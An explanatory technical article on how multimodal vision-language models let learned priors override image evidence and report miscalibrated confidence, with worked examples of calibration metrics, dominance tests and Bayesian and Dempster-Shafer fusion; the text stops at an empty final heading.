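# Modality dominance and misplaced confidence in multimodal AI models

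## How multimodal models combine inputs and express confidence

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. One widely used type, the vision-language model, takes images and text and produces text. When such a model answers a question about a picture, its answer depends on both the picture and the patterns it learned in training, which make some answers more likely before it processes the picture. Researchers call this learned tendency the prior.

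A multimodal model's prior expectations usually match the picture it is given. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives an example where the two conflict, a picture of a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder. Pirates in stories carry parrots, so a model asked to name the bird may answer "a parrot". This answer reads as fluently as a correct one would, and a user cannot tell that the model relied on its prior instead of the picture. But the open model LLaVA-NeXT answers "eagle" for this picture, and changes its answer only when the experimenters turn the bird gray.

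Now suppose the model answers "parrot" and reports 95% confidence. The prior has outweighed the evidence, which is a case of modality dominance, and the evidence does not support the reported confidence, which is misplaced confidence. To explain both, we need to know how the model turns a picture into an answer and where a number like 95% comes from.

### From picture to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts in a row. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built one in which the parts are easy to tell apart. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, an embedding. A projector, which is a much smaller network, converts every patch embedding into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted patches and the words of the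 question as one sequence, exactly as if the patches were words. For an image x, a question q and an answer a:

Z = P(E(x)),  p(a | x, q) = f(a | Z, emb(q))

Here E is the encoder, P the projector, f the language model, and emb(q) the question's words in embedded form.

In this model, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, so more than 99.9% of the parameters come from a language model that had learned from text alone. Most developers now instead train the encoder and language model together on images and text.

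The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the sequence before the next step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps, a formula that *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run, gives for the encoder-projector design in general:

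p(answer | image, question) = p(y₁ | image, question) × p(y₂ | image, question, y₁) × …

In the pirate example, the answer depends on the probabilities the model assigns to "eagle" and "parrot" at one position. The image patches that show the eagle, the wording of the question, and everything the model has learned about pirates affect both probabilities, and the output does not show how much each contributed.

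Removing the images from a test shows roughly how much a model can do without them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert-level questions about images, Lee and colleagues' model answered 56.8% of questions correctly with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. The benefit of the images varied by subject. On the older MMMU test, they raised the model's accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7% but did not improve its art score.

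The eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell compared include several other designs for taking in images. Some first condense the image into a small set of vectors. Llama-3.2 keeps the image out of the word sequence and feeds it to the language model through separate connections (cross-attention). Fuyu has no vision encoder and takes in raw image patches, while Emu3 converts the image into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text.

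### Early and late fusion

Fusion is the step in which a model combines several modalities into one prediction. Before vision-language models, the usual multimodal system was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of labels, and its designers had to decide when to fuse. In early fusion, they join the image and text features into one long list and train a single classifier on it. In late fusion, each modality has its own classifier, and the system merges their predictions. The survey *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017) lists averaging, voting, weighting by the noise in each channel, and training another model as ways to merge them.

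These designs are still in use. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) compares both, along with an intermediate version that joins the separate classifiers' raw scores before they become probabilities.

Early fusion can pick up fine-grained interactions between image and text that late fusion cannot. Late fusion copes more easily with a missing modality, and it also lets an engineer see when the modalities disagree. For the pirate's bird, suppose an image classifier gives eagle 0.7 and parrot 0.3, while a text classifier gives eagle 0.1 and parrot 0.9. The average is 0.4 for eagle and 0.6 for parrot, so the system still mistakes the eagle for a parrot, but the separate scores show the disagreement. A vision-language model outputs only the merged result, without separate scores for image and text.

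The vocabulary has changed since then, which can confuse people who read both older and newer papers. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses "late fusion" for a vision encoder attached to a language model, and "early fusion" for a single network that processes image patches and text together from the first layer. Under this newer definition, the three-part design above is late fusion, even though it never produces a separate prediction from the image.

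### Token confidence and stated confidence

A confidence figure such as 95% has two main sources in a vision-language model. One is token confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its answer when generating it. For a one-token answer, this is the token's probability. For longer answers, the token probabilities must be combined. Suppose a model writes "bald eagle", with probability 0.6 for "bald" and then 0.9 for "eagle". Multiplying these gives 0.54, but the product shrinks with every added word. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests this product among other measures. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses the plain average, 0.75, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, 0.73.

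Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or as a number when asked. Kim and Kang, for example, prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model generates that number token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the probability of the answer.

A model's stated confidence can be only loosely connected to its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. Altering that activity changed the stated confidence, but altering activity at the position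 that produces the answer's first token did not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately assesses how well the answer fits the question. They worked only with text, so the result does not show whether a vision-language model's assessment takes the picture into account.

Token confidence is also unstable because it depends on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the question alone and 0.73 after the prompt the model had originally answered.

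Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds to the problem. Once the reasoning contains the answer "parrot", the model is almost certain to repeat it, whether it is right or wrong. Welch and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B by blanking out the final answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. They then measured how well token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model scored without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So when a model reasons first, high token confidence may mean little more than that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

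Kumaran and colleagues note that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. An outside user must therefore rely on the model's stated confidence or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being right: of all the answers a model gives at 90%, about 90% should be correct. The standard summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

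ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and n the number of all answers. Take ten answers, five given at 0.9 and five at 0.5:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The model is overconfident in both groups, but the formula would count underconfidence the same way.

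ECE varies widely between models. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured models' stated confidence on MMMU-Pro and found an ECE of 0.047 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.496 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model that answered only 38.7% of the questions correctly.

Developers can often lower the ECE without retraining the model. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a T below 1 makes them more extreme, but the model's preferred answer stays the same. Developers choose T using a set of questions with known answers.

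The correction works only when new questions resemble the set used to fit it. Ferdous fitted T = 0.5 on clear photographs of food, where the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was about 0.9. With two possible outcomes, T = 0.5 squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1 and 0.90 becomes 0.99. The ECE on clear photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark versions of the photographs, accuracy dropped to 22% but confidence hardly changed, so the same correction raised confidence further and increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

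### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The ten answers in the table form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs, lower in 4, and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

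Suppose a different model gives ten answers, eight of them right, and assigns each a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so the confidence scores can't help identify the two errors. If the model had instead assigned 0.6 to the eight right answers and 0.5 to the two wrong ones, its ECE would be a poor 0.42, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1.

Something close to the first case occurs in practice. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, showed a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, clean and degraded versions of 100 food photographs and recorded its stated confidence and token confidence. Stated confidence had the better ECE, at 0.011 against 0.053, but its AUROC was only 0.56, against 0.95 for token confidence. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.98. Token confidence may not always be the better signal, though, because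 the models were small and the questions were easy ones with four options. Kim and Kang also found that the better signal can depend on the prompt in text-only models. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 in the original prompt, while stated confidence had 0.70.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains why a low expected calibration error (ECE) is easy to achieve. A model can learn how often it tends to be right on questions of a given difficulty without checking whether it perceived the current image correctly. For example, a model that is right on 95% of images and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it is just as confident about the images it misreads.

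### Abstention, coverage and monitoring

The main practical use of a confidence score is to decide when a model should not answer. In the simplest scheme, the system answers if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, either by declining or by asking for better evidence. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would give only five of the ten answers in the table, those with a confidence of 0.9. Coverage would then be 50%, and risk would fall from 50% to 40%. If the score is the same for every question, the system cannot trade coverage for lower risk, because any threshold makes it answer either every question or none.

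*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested the scheme on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no threshold, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. A threshold of 0.71 reduced coverage to 63.7% and the error rate to 9.4%. At 0.92, it answered only 52 questions and got one wrong. The threshold gives coarser control than a continuous scale suggests, because the model mostly states a few round values such as 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.625 to 0.71 reduced coverage by 24 percentage points, but raising it from 0.71 to 0.83 changed coverage by less than one point. The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

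Confidence monitoring applies the same threshold to a system in operation. Outputs below the threshold go to a person or a second system for checking, and outputs above it pass unchecked. With a threshold of 80%, the parrot output passes because its confidence is 95%.

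## What it means for one modality to dominate

Modality dominance occurs when one modality, or the prior, determines a model's answer more than its evidence warrants. Two conditions must hold. First, the answer follows one source and would stay the same if the other sources supported something else. Second, the other sources contain evidence the model can read and that should have changed the answer.

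In the pirate example, an experimenter can check both conditions by editing the picture. Let f(v, q) be the model's answer to question q about image v. Suppose v shows a parrot on the pirate's shoulder, and v′ is the same picture with an eagle instead. The prior dominates if

f(v′, q) = f(v, q) = "parrot"

even though the model says "eagle" when it sees the bird alone, without the pirate. How much influence a source warrants depends on its reliability. If the photograph is clear, it should settle a question about what it shows. If it is too dark to show the bird, "parrot" is a sensible guess, but 95% confidence would be justified only if about 95% of the birds in such pictures were parrots.

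*When Language Overrules* (2025) instead defines text dominance by attention, the weights that set how much a model draws on each token. One of its measures compares the attention per token for text with that for other inputs. Repeating tokens in the non-text input increased the imbalance without adding information. Attention can therefore shift while the evidence stays the same, and it does not show whether a different image would have changed the answer.

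### What dominance is not

One modality often has more influence because it is more informative. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, studied a model that counts the people in a crowd from a photograph and a sound recording. On their scale of reliance, the image scored 83 and the sound 9 with sharp photographs, compared with 66 and 24 with poor ones. A picture usually shows the size of a crowd better than a recording does, so a good model should rely mostly on the picture and use the sound more when the picture gets worse, as this one did.

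Dominance also differs from a modality preference, which is a tendency to follow one source when two disagree. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) measures this by giving models an image and a text that support different answers. Ordinary tests can miss such a preference. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, found that Qwen3-VL gave the answer the image supported in 85.4% of cases when it had only the image, and the answer the text supported in 87.9% when it had only the text. When the two agreed, it was right 94.5% of the time. When they disagreed, it followed the image in 47.3% of cases and the text in 42.2%. If a photograph shows a blue car, the caption says the car is red, and nothing indicates which is wrong, either answer shows a preference but not dominance, although high confidence in either would be misplaced.

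Hallucination is a broader term than dominance, and usually means that a model describes something the input does not contain, whatever the cause. If a model reports a parrot that is not in the image, the error is dominance when it comes from an expectation of parrots, but not when it comes from misreading blurred feathers.

Dominance can also occur without hallucination, for example when an image overrides the question. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an unrelated image and asked for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day. The options were "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". Both models detected that the question did not fit but still chose "sour", which may correctly describe the image but does not answer the question. One model's confidence was 1.0 and the other's was 0.95.

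Finally, a model may fail to perceive the image accurately. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo et al., 2025) gave models 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests, with each question and its diagram in a single image, and also had them transcribe the text. The transcriptions of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open model, scored 2.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, and it answered 25.6% of the questions correctly, about the same as random guessing. A model that cannot read a question will usually get it wrong, however much weight it gives to its prior. Poor perception and over-reliance on the prior can also occur together, because a model that gets less information from the image may rely more on its prior.

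### Early visual question answering

Researchers first studied dominance in detail in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. The standard dataset, VQA, had about 614,000 questions on 204,000 images, and many of the answers were predictable from the wording of the question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" correctly answered 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" correctly answered 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the image and mostly asked about things that were there.

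Goyal and colleagues then balanced the dataset by pairing images that gave different answers to the same question. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must get at least one of the two wrong. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. For instance, it was hard to find a banana that was not yellow. MCB, the winner of a 2016 competition on the original dataset, scored 60.4% on that dataset and 54.2% on the balanced one. The score of a model given only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%.

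Priors still helped on the balanced dataset, because the training and test questions had similar answers. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues therefore re-sorted the questions so that the common answers differed between training and test. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kinds of images stayed the same. MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% on the ordinary split to 36.3% on the new one. On the new split's yes/no questions, it scored 41.0%, worse than random guessing, which suggests that it carried over the wrong expectation from training.

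This design works when the experimenter controls the training data, as Agrawal and colleagues did. Today's vision-language models learn their priors from vast collections of text and images, so researchers can't rearrange the answers in the same way and mostly change the input instead.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask the same questions without the image, as in the MMMU-Pro example earlier. A model that still does well can answer many of the questions from the text alone, but it may have used the images when it had them.

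Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, combined this test with a design that keeps the image fixed and varies the question. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. One was a harder version of the original question, and two were built from smaller questions about details in the image. For the hardest, Gemini saw only the image, so the original wording could not give anything away. Eleven models answered with the image, and six smaller open ones also answered without it. These are the accuracies of four of them, in percent:

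| Model | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Hardest question, with image | Hardest question, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

All eleven models did worst on the questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone. Singla and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models rely on textual priors, but the no-image scores are hard to reconcile with this, at least for the original questions. A model that was answering from the text should have kept much of its accuracy without the image, and these models lost nearly all of it. The no-image test shows that the questions require the image, but not that the models ignored the image when they got the harder questions wrong.

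Those questions may just be harder. Singla and colleagues had Claude rate the questions' difficulty on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.07, against 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini had supplied for them. In another experiment, on one of the middle variants, the researchers gave the models the smaller questions behind each new question, along with the right answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 18 percentage points, which suggests that the models had lacked visual details or reasoning steps.

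Scores without the image also depend on the answer format. The new questions in this benchmark ask for free-form answers, which are hard to guess. On VMMU, which is multiple-choice, five proprietary models averaged 51.5% without the visual evidence and 72.7% with it. Random guessing scores 25.9%.

### Shuffling images or texts

Instead of removing an image, one can replace it with the image from another question. Madaan and colleagues prefer this because a blank image is unlike anything a model normally receives and may cause unpredictable behavior. A shuffled image is at least a normal one. Gat and colleagues turned this into a measure, the perceptual score:

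P(image) = (accuracy with the right images − accuracy with shuffled images) / Z

Dividing by Z makes scores comparable. Z can be the model's own accuracy or the largest possible improvement over always giving the most common answer. The crowd-counting scores above use the second version. As an example of the first, LXMERT, a 2019 model, scored 69.0% on the balanced VQA questions and 36.5% with shuffled images. Dividing the difference by the original 69.0% gives an image score of 47%. The question score, calculated the same way, was 60%.

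The perceptual score showed that some of the apparent progress on the re-sorted dataset owed little to the images. CSS, the best model Gat and colleagues tested on it, answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones. The dataset was designed to penalize reliance on priors, but CSS used extra training examples that had changed the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, giving it a different prior that happened to help on the test. When Gat and colleagues trained an older model, LMH, on examples from the CSS training, its overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

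Madaan and colleagues shuffled the images or questions in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and took the majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, the models scored 35 points above chance with the right question and a random image. On MMBench, they scored 41 points above chance with the right image and a random question. The answer options were not shuffled, so the models could often pick the one that matched the image. Only four of the benchmarks required both inputs overall, and some of those still had categories of questions that the models could often answer from the text.

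An average over a whole dataset can hide opposite effects. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that some shuffled images come from questions with the same right answer and others from questions with a different one. The two kinds push accuracy in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out. A random image may also be so clearly irrelevant that a model is right to disregard it. The paired images of Goyal and colleagues are a stricter test, because the question makes sense for both images but has a different answer for each.

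### Counting which source the model follows

In conflict tests, researchers give a model an image and a text that support different answers and count which one it follows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, define the text-following ratio as

TFR = answers that follow the text / answers that follow either the text or the image

This ratio shows directly what happens when sources disagree, but it depends on both the model's leaning and the clarity of the sources. For the Qwen3-VL results above, the ratio is 42.2 / (42.2 + 47.3), or 47%. Pan and colleagues then blurred the images. At the strongest blur, the model still gave the right answer from the image alone in 65.1% of cases, but in conflicts it followed the image in only 3.2% and the text in 84.7%. The ratio rose to 96%, although the model had not changed.

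To separate the two influences, Zhang and colleagues give the model each source alone and measure the entropy H of its answer probabilities, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. They then calculate the relative uncertainty:

ΔH = 2 × (H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

A negative value means the model is more certain when it answers from the text. The balance point is the value at which the model follows each source half the time. If it is below zero, the model leans toward the image, because the text must be clearer than the image to be followed equally often. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower balance point than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, so it leaned more strongly toward images. Qwen2-VL still followed the image more often, mainly because more of the test images were easy for it.

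Even the balance point cannot show which source the model should have followed. Entropy measures how certain the model is about its answer from a source, and the model can be certain of an answer based on a false caption. A single ratio may also partly reflect the order of the inputs. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL favored whichever came second, the image or the text.

### Errors that repeat the no-image answer

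These measures all describe averages, but Dang and colleagues looked at individual mistakes. They recorded each model's answer without the visual evidence and again with it, and counted a "sticky-prior error" whenever the second answer was wrong and identical to the first. On average, 42% of the errors made by five proprietary models were sticky-prior errors. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors, on 12% of the questions, but had the highest share of sticky ones, at 47%.

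Dang and colleagues take this to mean that the models effectively ignored the visual evidence in nearly half of their errors. That estimate is probably too high, because some matches are coincidences. Most of the questions have three wrong options, so a model's two wrong answers will match about a third of the time even if they are unrelated. Some wrong options are also more likely to be chosen than others, and a model that gets a formula wrong may make the same mistake with or without the diagram. So the 42% includes errors that have nothing to do with the image, and Dang and colleagues do not estimate how many.

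Some of these models were also very overconfident. GPT-4.1 answered 52% of the VMMU questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was 97%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was underconfident, with 74% accuracy and an average stated confidence of 57%. Dang and colleagues did not report confidence separately for sticky-prior errors, so it is unclear whether models are more confident when they repeat a prior than when they make other mistakes.

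### Three hard cases

Some questions can be answered without the image. Madaan and colleagues describe models that give the correct number of Earth's layers when the picture is an unrelated diagram of a brain, and they call this a failure of multimodal reasoning. It is not dominance under the definition above, because the picture contains no evidence about the Earth that should have changed the answer. Dang and colleagues found that 7% of the VMMU questions were answerable from the text alone, and high confidence on such questions can be justified. The image would matter if the question were how many layers a diagram shows, because the diagram could differ from the textbook.

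An image may also merely confirm the text. If a caption says "a pirate with an eagle" and the picture shows the same, the model will probably answer "eagle" with or without the picture. This does not mean that the text dominates, because the model may use both sources when it has them. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that models benefit from agreement, since Qwen3-VL was right more often with matching sources than with either one alone. Testing for dominance requires keeping the caption and replacing the eagle in the picture with a parrot. If the model still answers "eagle" when asked what the picture shows, the text dominates.

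The hardest case is a correct answer that the model reaches without using the image. A model that always answers "parrot" is correct when the pirate has a parrot, but this is still dominance because the model would give the same answer for an eagle. Such answers may be common. Gemini 3 Pro answered 64% of the VMMU questions correctly without the visual evidence, mostly by using subject knowledge or eliminating implausible options. Dang and colleagues could confirm only 56 questions as possibly memorized. This approach is reasonable when the visual evidence is missing, but when the image is available, it produces correct answers only if the image matches the expectation. Accuracy counts these answers as successes, and the sticky-prior analysis leaves them out because it covers only errors. Detecting them requires changing the image so that the expected answer becomes wrong.

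## How confidence should change when sources are combined

Changing the image shows whether it affects a model's answer, but not how much it should. We can judge the model's confidence by comparing it with the probability of the answer given the prior and everything the inputs show, combined correctly. If a model reports 95% and the correct combination gives 60%, its confidence is misplaced even if the answer turns out to be right. We can calculate this probability exactly only in constructed examples, because nobody knows the exact numbers needed for real photographs. Constructed examples are still useful because they show which ways of combining sources produce more certainty than the sources support.

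### The product rule

Suppose that two sources, s₁ and s₂, bear on the same question, and that y is one of the possible answers. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | s₁, s₂) ∝ P(y) × P(s₁, s₂ | y)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every answer and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Now assume that the sources are conditionally independent. This means that for any given right answer, what one source shows carries no information about what the other will show. The last term then splits in two:

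P(y | s₁, s₂) ∝ P(y) × P(s₁ | y) × P(s₂ | y)

P(y) is the prior, and P(s₁ | y) is how often the first source would look the way it does if y were the right answer.

The pirate example combines a prior with one source, the image. If 99% of the birds on pirates' shoulders are parrots, the prior odds are 99 to 1 for parrot. Suppose the photograph is blurred and favors eagle 7 to 3, meaning that an eagle is 7/3 times as likely as a parrot to produce such an image. Multiplying the odds gives 99 × 3 to 1 × 7, or 297 to 7, so the correct answer is parrot, with a probability of about 98%. If the photograph is instead sharp and favors eagle 999 to 1, the odds are 999 to 99 for eagle, and the correct answer is eagle, with a probability of about 91%.

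A model can be right to follow a prior against the image, as when it answers "parrot" at 98% for the blurred photograph. Answering "parrot" at 95% for the sharp photograph is modality dominance. But "eagle" at 99.9% would also be overconfident there, because that figure comes from the image alone and ignores how rare eagles are on pirates.

*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) derives a version of the rule for classifiers that output probabilities. If the prior is uniform and the sources are conditionally independent and each calibrated, one can multiply their probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1. When one source gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as averaging. The two methods differ when the sources agree. If both give 0.9, the average is 0.9, but the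 product rule gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, because two independent sources are unlikely to both be wrong.

In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose the simpler standard that a model's confidence should never rise when it loses a modality. They found that three existing classifiers violated this standard on a large share of test samples, and that adding a training penalty for violations improved calibration.

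However, the principle is too strict as a rule for single cases. In the pirate example, the correct confidence is 99% without the photograph and 98% with the blurred one. Suppose that blurred photographs favor the true bird 7 to 3 in 70% of cases and the wrong bird by the same odds in the rest. Then about 30% of the photographs favor eagle and lower the confidence to 97.7%, while the others raise it to 99.6%. The average is 99%, the same as without any photograph. A model that combined everything correctly would therefore violate the principle on about 30% of these pictures. On average, though, extra information cannot lower the correct confidence.

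### Counting the same evidence twice

The product rule produces too much certainty when its independence assumption fails. If the second source at 0.9 is a copy of the first, the correct answer is still 0.9, but the rule gives 0.988. A second copy raises it to 0.999. Such copying is common with images and text. A caption written while looking at the picture repeats some of the picture's evidence, and a caption written by someone who assumed that pirates have parrots repeats the prior.

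Even a partial overlap in errors makes agreement between sources less reliable. Usama and Jung measured the correlation between the errors of their speech and text classifiers on IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional conversations. It averaged 0.16 in size, which they call modest. Suppose that two sources are each right 90% of the time on a question with two answers, and that their errors have a correlation of 0.16. When both favor "parrot", they are wrong 2.9% of the time, more than double the 1.2% that the product rule gives.

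A system can also count the prior twice. If an image classifier was trained on pictures of pirates, nearly all with parrots, its output already includes that prior. If it is calibrated on such pictures and gives eagle a probability of 0.7, that is the final probability. Multiplying by the 99-to-1 prior again would wrongly raise the probability of parrot to 0.98. Combining two classifiers that include the same prior requires dividing the product of their outputs by that prior once. Usama and Jung avoid this step by assuming a uniform prior.

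### Readings that disagree

Perception researchers study the same problem with quantities such as size and position. In *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002), people judged the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the experimenters added noise to the visual display, people relied more on touch, by about as much as the product rule predicts.

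If the two readings x₁ and x₂ have Gaussian errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², multiplying the two bell curves gives another bell curve:

estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In a two-cue model that researchers have fitted to vision-language models, the more precise reading gets more weight, and the combined variance is smaller than the variance of either reading. But the formula for the combined variance does not include the readings themselves, so it gives the same certainty however far apart they are.

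Suppose the ridge looks 50 mm high, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and feels 54 mm high, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The combined estimate is 51.4 mm, with a standard deviation of 2.4 mm. If the ridge instead feels 90 mm high, the combined estimate is 64.4 mm and its standard deviation is still 2.4 mm, even though the estimate is now almost five standard deviations from the visual reading and more than six from the tactile one.

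The rescaling step causes this. When the peaks of two bell curves are far apart, their product is extremely low everywhere, which is a sign that something is wrong. Rescaling the product to add up to 1 removes that sign.

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, repair the model by adding a second hypothesis, that the two readings have different causes. Someone who sees a 50 mm ridge and feels a 90 mm one is probably touching something else. If p is the prior probability of a common cause, then

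P(same | x₁, x₂) = p × P(x₁, x₂ | same) / [p × P(x₁, x₂ | same) + (1 − p) × P(x₁, x₂ | different)]

The final estimate is a weighted average of the combined reading and the single reading that the question is about, with more weight on the combined reading when a common cause is more likely. In the experiment, people saw a flash, heard a sound and reported where each came from. The flash shifted the reported position of the sound more when the two were close together than when they were far apart, as the model predicts.

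The table applies this to the ridge. It assumes that a common cause has a prior probability of 50% and that separate objects are equally likely to have any height up to 100 mm. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Felt height | Always combining | Chance of a common cause | Height of the seen ridge, allowing for different causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 mm | 51.4 ± 2.4 mm | 85% | 51.2 ± 2.5 mm |
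| 60 mm | 53.6 ± 2.4 mm | 52% | 51.9 ± 3.2 mm |
| 90 mm | 64.4 ± 2.4 mm | near 0% | 50.0 ± 3.0 mm |

In the middle row, a person who looks at the ridge and touches it is less certain than one who only looks, whose estimate has a standard deviation of 3.0 mm. In the last row, the felt height no longer affects the estimate. Images and text can likewise have different causes. For instance, a caption may belong to another picture, and this is more likely the more sharply the caption and the image disagree. The caption should then lose its influence on answers about what the picture shows.

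### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

A probability of 0.5 for each of two answers can mean that two good sources contradict each other or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory was designed to represent missing evidence separately. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) explains that the theory lets a source assign belief, called mass, to sets of answers as well as to single answers. Given a blurred photograph, a source might assign 0.3 to "eagle" and 0.7 to "eagle or parrot", which leaves 0.7 undecided between the two.

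To combine two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the set of answers that both masses allow. The products of pairs with no answer in common add up to the conflict, C. The rule discards these products and divides the rest by 1 − C.

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumor, while a second gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule treats the other 0.9999 as conflict, discards it, and divides by the 0.0001 that remains. The tumor therefore gets a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

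The ordinary product rule gives the same result, since Usama and Jung show that the two rules coincide when the sources leave nothing undecided. The tumor gets 100% because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, which leaves only the tumor. If each doctor instead gives the other's diagnosis 0.1% and the tumor 0.9%, the tumor drops to 4%, and meningitis and concussion get 48% each. That change of a tenth of a percentage point is far smaller than any doctor or classifier can judge.

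### Evidential classifiers

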